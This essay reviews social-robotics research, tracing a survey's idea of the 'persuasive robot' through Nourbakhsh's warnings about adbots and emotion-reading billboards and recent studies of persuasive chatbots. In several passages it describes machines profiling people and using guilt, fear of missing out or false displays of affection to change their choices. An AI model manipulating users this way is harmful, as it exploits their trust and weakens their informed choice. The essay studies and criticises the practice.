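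Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn could reply that they were listing what a designer has to build, and that their survey of applications covered the settings. This defence is fair for the technical report, but not for the shorter journal article.

Deng and colleagues extend one component, embodiment. They reviewed 65 studies from 2003 to 2017 on whether a physical body measurably affects social interaction. To the survey's definition of embodiment they add the role of posture, movement and facial expression in interaction between people. They want to know when a robot is worth the extra money over a character on a screen. This is awkward to ask under the survey's definition, because the character may count as embodied too. But because the definition treats embodiment as a matter of degree, it gives researchers a reason to ask which channels help, which a simple comparison of robot and screen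 can hide.

Baraka and colleagues also place socially assistive robots, which help people mainly through social interaction, within the survey's larger class of socially interactive robots. They cite Feil-Seifer and colleagues, who suggested using such robots in therapy for cognitive disorders, as company for elderly people and in special education. The technical report had already described early examples, including Paro, a robotic seal pup for children and elderly people.

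Other writers cite the survey only in passing. For example, the paper on multimodal interaction attributes Dautenhahn and Billard's stricter definition to Fong and colleagues. A citation count would give that paper the same weight as the framework by Baraka and colleagues.

### From scripts to language models

Fong and colleagues called it a grand challenge to build a robot that could converse like a human peer, and for years afterwards robots mostly followed scripts. Reimann and colleagues reviewed 68 papers, all from 2005 or later, on robots' dialogue managers. A dialogue manager is the program that keeps track of a conversation, interprets what the person says in context, decides what the robot says and when, and coordinates the conversation with the rest of the robot. In 45 of the papers, programmers had written the manager's rules by hand. Another 12 papers described managers that learned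 from data, and 11 described managers that combined the two approaches.

The simplest handwritten manager is a state machine like the one behind Minerva's moods. Each state is a point in the conversation, and the person's answer determines the next one. A frame-based manager has blanks to fill, such as a person's food preferences, and the person can fill them in any order. Some of the learning managers learned by trial and error, with a reward for completing the task and a penalty for every unnecessary question. All of these managers limited a robot to the kinds of conversation that its designers had planned for or collected data about.

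Reimann and colleagues found no robot that relied purely on end-to-end learning, in which a single trained system turns what the person says into a reply. They say the obstacles were a shortage of data, the need for robots to be robust, and designers' wish to control conversations in which mistakes were serious.

Large language models, which learn to produce text from enormous amounts of writing, largely remove the first obstacle. A designer no longer needs thousands of recorded conversations with the robot, or a separate state for every turn, and the robot doesn't have to keep to one topic. The other two obstacles remain. A programmer can read through a whole script but not everything a language model might say, which is a serious drawback in a robot that reminds people to take their medicine.

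A robot also needs more than text to hold a conversation. In 24 of the 68 papers, the robot could work out which object or place a person meant. Someone who says "put that over there" expects the robot to know which mug and which table they mean. The robot also has to notice when the person has finished speaking, and look in the right direction while it listens. A language model can help with these tasks only if other parts of the robot send it images and sound in time.

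Fluent speech may worsen a problem the survey raised, that people expect more of a robot than it can do. The clumsy speech of earlier robots at least gave people some warning of their limits. If Kiesler and Goetz were right that dialogue shapes people's idea of a robot more than appearance does, people will expect a robot that talks like a well-read adult to have an adult's eyesight, memory and judgement too.

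Better conversation also doesn't guarantee that people will do what a robot suggests, such as exercise. Goetz and Kiesler used a robot exercise coach to test the value of charm. Researchers still study such coaches at Carnegie Mellon, where Hata (2026) combined one with a conversation system, which lets a coach say much more.

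## From persuasion as a use to persuasion as a danger

Early in the survey, Fong and colleagues list areas where social interaction by a robot is desirable. One is "robot as persuasive machine", an idea they take from B. J. Fogg, who studied computers as a means of persuasion. Such a robot is used to change people's behaviour, feelings or attitudes. Their example is autism therapy, where a robot mediates between a child and other people.

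Persuasion looks harmless in this example because a therapist sets the goal, the child should benefit, and the family knows why the robot is there. But the definition doesn't require any of these conditions. It also covers a shop robot that changes customers' behaviour by talking them into buying a more expensive phone.

Fong and colleagues raise the possibility of harm about forty pages later in the technical report, among the open questions. They quote Restivo's remark that robotics engineers seem driven to "program out" human traits they dislike, and ask whether social robots will therefore always be "benign" by design. They suggest that researchers investigate the negative consequences of bringing such robots into society. They also doubt that people will accept detailed user models if the robot has to record their habits, and ask whether a robot that has a model of someone should be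 able to notice that the person is acting erratically and do something about it.

These questions concern what a robot may record and when it may intervene. Fong, Nourbakhsh and Dautenhahn don't ask what happens when a robot uses its user model to decide how to persuade the user. Nourbakhsh's warnings from 2013 on are largely about this use of user models. He doesn't mention the survey in his 2015 essay on the subject, so the connection between the survey and his warnings is inferred from comparing the texts. He may have changed his mind about persuasion or been reacting to changes in the advertising business.

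### From adbots to billboards that watch people

*Robot Futures* (Nourbakhsh, 2013) describes several ways robots could make life worse, and then a way to avoid them. Its chapters open with short pieces of science fiction. The chapter on marketing, "New mediocracy", is about what the publisher calls "adbots", which offer each person a customised, interactive message.

Many of these robots have no body in the usual sense. According to a review in the North Coast Journal, Nourbakhsh includes programs that work mostly online. Some of these already learned what customers liked, influenced their choices and charged them different prices for the same product. With a camera added, such a program could use the make of a car pulling into a fast-food car park to predict what the driver would order.

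Carnegie Mellon University's (2013) announcement of the book reports Nourbakhsh's view that robots could strengthen large institutions and make individuals less accountable. It also describes his plan for robots that give communities more power, so he was not turning against robotics. In a May 2015 video, *Why we need to use robots to empower people*, Nourbakhsh calls for putting people ahead of profits and warns that people may lose their identity if machines start to look more like them.

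Nourbakhsh made his case about persuasion most fully in *The Coming Robot Dystopia*, an essay in the July/August 2015 issue of *Foreign Affairs*. Tobe (2015), in *In the future, robots will be ubiquitous*, named it as one of four noteworthy articles in the issue. Nourbakhsh started from a change in how companies make money. Customers used to pay for a product, but online they often get a service free while the company earns money from information about their behaviour. He expected cameras and other sensors to bring this arrangement into streets and shops.

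Nourbakhsh's main example is a billboard that tracks the pupils of passers-by from several metres away and estimates their age and sex. It reads their faces for signs of mood, shows them a message, and records how they react and what they buy. After thousands of people, its operator has a history of which messages work on which kinds of customer. Nourbakhsh compares this to the shopping centre in the film *Minority Report*, where advertisements call out to the hero by name. He fears that machines could become so good at influencing people that they turn people into automatons.

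Gaze tracking was unreliable at the time of the survey, but by 2015, according to Nourbakhsh, researchers at Carnegie Mellon and elsewhere were developing pupil tracking that would work on passers-by. Gaze tracking helps a robot follow a conversation, but advertisers can also use it to learn which part of a poster caught someone's eye.

Nourbakhsh later wrote a textbook with Keating on the wider effects of AI, *AI & Humanity* (2019), which has chapters on surveillance and agency. Penguin Australia's page for the book (2020) lists its publication date as 10 March 2020. The readings include Frederick Douglass's account of his life, for what it shows about literacy and agency, and Simon Head's criticism of surveillance and automation at Amazon, which extends the concern about surveillance from customers to workers.

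### The argument and the evidence for it

Nourbakhsh doesn't set out his argument as a list, but it depends on four premises and a conclusion:

1. People respond to social cues from machines.
2. Machines can learn which cues work on which people.
3. The companies that operate the machines profit from changing what people do.
4. People can't see what a machine knows about them or who directs it.
5. Their choices therefore become less informed and less free.

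Good evidence that people respond to social cues predates the survey. Saunderson (2021), in *Robots can be companions, caregivers, collaborators — and social influencers*, describes the Media Equation experiments at Stanford in the 1990s. People spent a few minutes with a computer that behaved socially but had no face or limbs, then gave feedback about it on either the same computer or another one across the room. They were kinder when they answered on the computer they were judging, as if it might take offence.

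An experiment with the humanoid robot Pepper gives more direct evidence of persuasion than people's politeness to computers does. According to *Persuasive robotics*, a page from the security company Prosegur, Pepper tried to persuade people to change their answers in attention and memory tasks. It was more persuasive when it acted as a fellow participant than as an authority figure, and the authoritative version put some people off.

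That result doesn't contradict the earlier exercise study, in which people complied more with a serious robot than with a playful one, because a serious robot need not be bossy. But the two findings are hard to combine, and a company that wanted to sell insurance could not tell from them which manner to choose. It would have to try several and count the sales. The second premise is so important to Nourbakhsh's argument because a machine that can test its own behaviour can do this without a theory of persuasion.

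Minerva did a simple version of this between its museum tours, but it learned only what worked on a crowd. Nourbakhsh's billboard would go further by sorting people into types, though it would get only a few seconds of their attention. Conversational AI can in principle adapt to one person, and Lachman (2026) argues in *Is your AI chatbot manipulating you?* that chatbots have changed persuasion for this reason. Lachman writes that a language model may be able to use a person's photos and posts, as well as hundreds of earlier chats about relationships, children, health and money.

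A system that has all this information may not be able to use it well. To Vima reports that companies selling such systems say they can judge a person's emotional state from text, voice or face and adjust their persuasion to match, but sellers have a reason to exaggerate. A proper test would give the same chatbot to two groups and let it see personal details about only one. If it persuaded both groups equally well, the user model would add little to the danger of persuasion, though the privacy problem would remain.

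Chatbots can persuade people. In UBC Science's *Can AI persuade you to go vegan—or harm yourself?* (2025), the computer scientist Vered Shwartz discusses research at the University of British Columbia that found language models more persuasive than humans. The models' vocabulary, apparent empathy and ability to produce practical resources within seconds all helped. Lin and colleagues published an experiment in *Nature* in 2025 on conversations about political candidates. *Study Results Identify Perils of AI* quotes their finding of "significant treatment effects on candidate preferences", larger than the effects of traditional advertising. The effects could still be modest, because "significant" in statistics means that chance is an unlikely explanation, and a single political advertisement is not very persuasive.

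None of the chatbot results depended on a robot body. The Pepper experiment compared two roles for the same robot, so it doesn't show that a body helps either, and a Pepper on a screen might have done as well. Kidd and Breazeal's weight-loss coach is better evidence for a physical robot, because people kept their records for longer with it than with a computer. This suggests that a body may be useful to anyone who wants to hold a person's attention for weeks. A body can also carry cameras into places where people don't type. Even the billboard is embodied to some degree by the survey's definition, since it senses passers-by and changes what they see.

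The premise about profit is easier to accept for some machines than for others. Individual pricing is the clearest case, because the customer loses whatever the company gains by charging them more. A hospital that uses a robot to encourage exercise has less reason to work against its patients. Lachman reports that chatbots appeal to guilt, the fear of missing out and people's tendency to do what others do. A company might want its chatbot to use these tactics whether or not its product is good, since they work without giving the customer a reason to buy it.

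Lachman also uses a billboard as an example, but of harmless persuasion. Everyone knows that an ordinary billboard is there to sell something, and anyone can walk away from it. Nourbakhsh's billboard, however, watches passers-by, who may not notice. He adds that people may also not know whom they are dealing with because a robot with "adjustable autonomy" can switch between running by itself and taking orders from a human operator. In a passage from *Robot Futures* quoted by Horning (2013) in *Bot Like Me*, Nourbakhsh writes that advances in control "act as a veil" over the robot's true identity.

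A label saying "this is a machine" would reveal only part of what is hidden from people. The people in the Pepper experiment could see that they were talking to a robot, and it influenced them anyway. It would be more useful to tell people what the machine is trying to get them to do and what it knows about them. An experiment could test whether they would then resist by giving this information to half of the participants.

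A machine can persuade people without making them less free. Nourbakhsh argues that democracy and markets both need people who are informed and able to choose, and that machines that study behaviour threaten both conditions. But if language models persuade partly by supplying useful material quickly, some of the people they persuade will be better informed. Someone who gives up meat after reading accurate information about nutrition has not lost any freedom. The case is different if the chatbot detected that this person was lonely and expressed approval only if they gave up meat. Experiments that only measure whether people changed their minds can't distinguish these cases, so they are much better evidence that machines are persuasive than that people are less free.

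### Objections

The survey's own example counts against treating persuasion as a danger. Children in therapy may gain from a robot that changes how they behave, and so may adults who want to exercise more. Nourbakhsh could reply that these people, or their carers, have chosen the goal. A home robot that quietly encouraged its owner to give more to charity might do a lot of good, but the owner would not have chosen that goal and could reasonably object on finding out. A good test is whether the robot would still influence its owner once the owner knew about it.

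Another objection is that the effects are small or unpredictable, as when Pepper's show of authority put people off. But small effects matter more to the company than to the person. If a billboard changes one decision in a hundred, it affects few of the people who walk past, but an operator with a million passers-by gains ten thousand sales. Backfiring gives people some protection from a salesman with one fixed style, but much less from a system that records its failures and stops repeating them.

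Horning instead complains that Nourbakhsh never reconciles his scenarios with each other. In the chapter on marketing, companies use robots to control what people want. In another chapter, which Nourbakhsh adapted as *When DIY Robots Invade*, ordinary people build so many robots that a neighbour's creation may turn up in the vegetable garden. Horning asks whether robots will belong to the public or to corporations and states, and how the disasters might weaken or cancel each other.

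This is a fair criticism of the book as a forecast, but it weakens the warning about persuasion less, because both things can happen at once. The internet has both large advertising companies and a great deal of home-made spam, and the spam has not freed anyone from the advertising. Still, Horning is right that the outcome depends on who already has power. A hobbyist may be able to build an annoying robot but is unlikely to own a citywide sensor network.

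Horning also objects to Nourbakhsh's interest in how people and robots treat each other. In his view, relations between humans and robots are disguised relations among humans, and talk of "robot cruelty" makes it easier to overlook the cruelty of people. He thinks robots already serve as scapegoats for things like intrusive surveillance. On this account, a company, not the billboard, wants to sell something, and describing the billboard as a clever manipulator helps that company avoid blame.

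Nourbakhsh partly agrees, since he warns in the book that no one is solely responsible for what complex robotic systems do. Horning's point strengthens the premise about profit, but it also means that if robots act for human interests, making them behave better will not be a sufficient remedy unless someone also restrains the people who benefit.

Horning also worries that a system predicting people's behaviour treats their past choices as a consistent set of preferences, when people are often ambivalent and want different things on different days. The system then arranges what they see to fit those preferences. Someone who bought fast food during a bad month may go on seeing offers for it long after deciding to eat better. No single offer has to be very persuasive for this to matter, because the system influences which choices come up at all.

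### Nourbakhsh's remedies

In the 2015 essay, Nourbakhsh proposes that everyone taking a robotics degree should study ethics and some sociology. He points out that civil engineers have to study ethics because a badly designed bridge can hurt many people, but that hardly any American robotics programme required it in depth. His textbook with Keating, which began as a Carnegie Mellon course combining the humanities and science, is an attempt at something similar. Such courses may help engineers notice a problem, but an engineer who has taken one may still work for a company whose income depends on the billboard. Nourbakhsh also wants governments to build institutions that can manage the arrival of robots, which is probably the more important proposal for advertising.

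Second, he proposes that a robot that follows fixed instructions and makes no decisions of its own should appear as limited as it is, without a face, human-like speech or displays of emotion. He writes that a robotic vacuum cleaner shouldn't tell its owner that it missed him while he was at work.

This conflicts with one of Fong and colleagues' arguments for functional design, that "even limited social expression" can make a robot easier to use. A vacuum cleaner that announces when its bin is full saves its owner from checking. That announcement is true, whereas a robot's claim to have missed someone is false and serves only to create attachment. A rule against false displays of feeling would remove most of what Nourbakhsh dislikes and keep most of what the survey recommends. It would also fit the survey's advice about "robot-ness".

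The trade-off is harder to avoid in more capable robots. Young (2021), in *Danger! This robot may be trying to manipulate you*, observes that designers make social robots human-like to support communication, and that this can also make them dangerously persuasive. A friendly voice that helps a visitor find the exit may also persuade the visitor to buy more in the gift shop. Some researchers are still trying to make robots more appealing. In October 2026, the robotics site Robohub reported on research suggesting that animal-like or anime-style faces and voices could maximise the emotional appeal of robot companions.

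The rule about faces would also not cover Nourbakhsh's main example, a billboard that can track pupils and test messages without a face or a voice. It would not cover a text chatbot either, since a chatbot has no face. The rule deals with machines that seem to understand more than they do, whereas the billboard has more information about people than its appearance suggests.

Nourbakhsh's third proposal is closer to that problem. He argues that if roboticists want to build machines that set goals, make decisions and seem human, people must be able to question those machines about what they know and intend. This reverses the roles in Fong's collaborative control system, where the robot asked the questions. Language models now make it much easier to build a robot that will answer.

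The answers also have to be true, and a machine designed to persuade might give convincing but false answers about its own motives. A robot may also lack the relevant facts, such as how a company uses the robot's recordings. Horning's criticism suggests putting the questions to the operator instead. For an adbot, the useful answers would be who paid for the message, what personal data it used and whether other customers saw a different price. A regulator could check these answers against the company's records.
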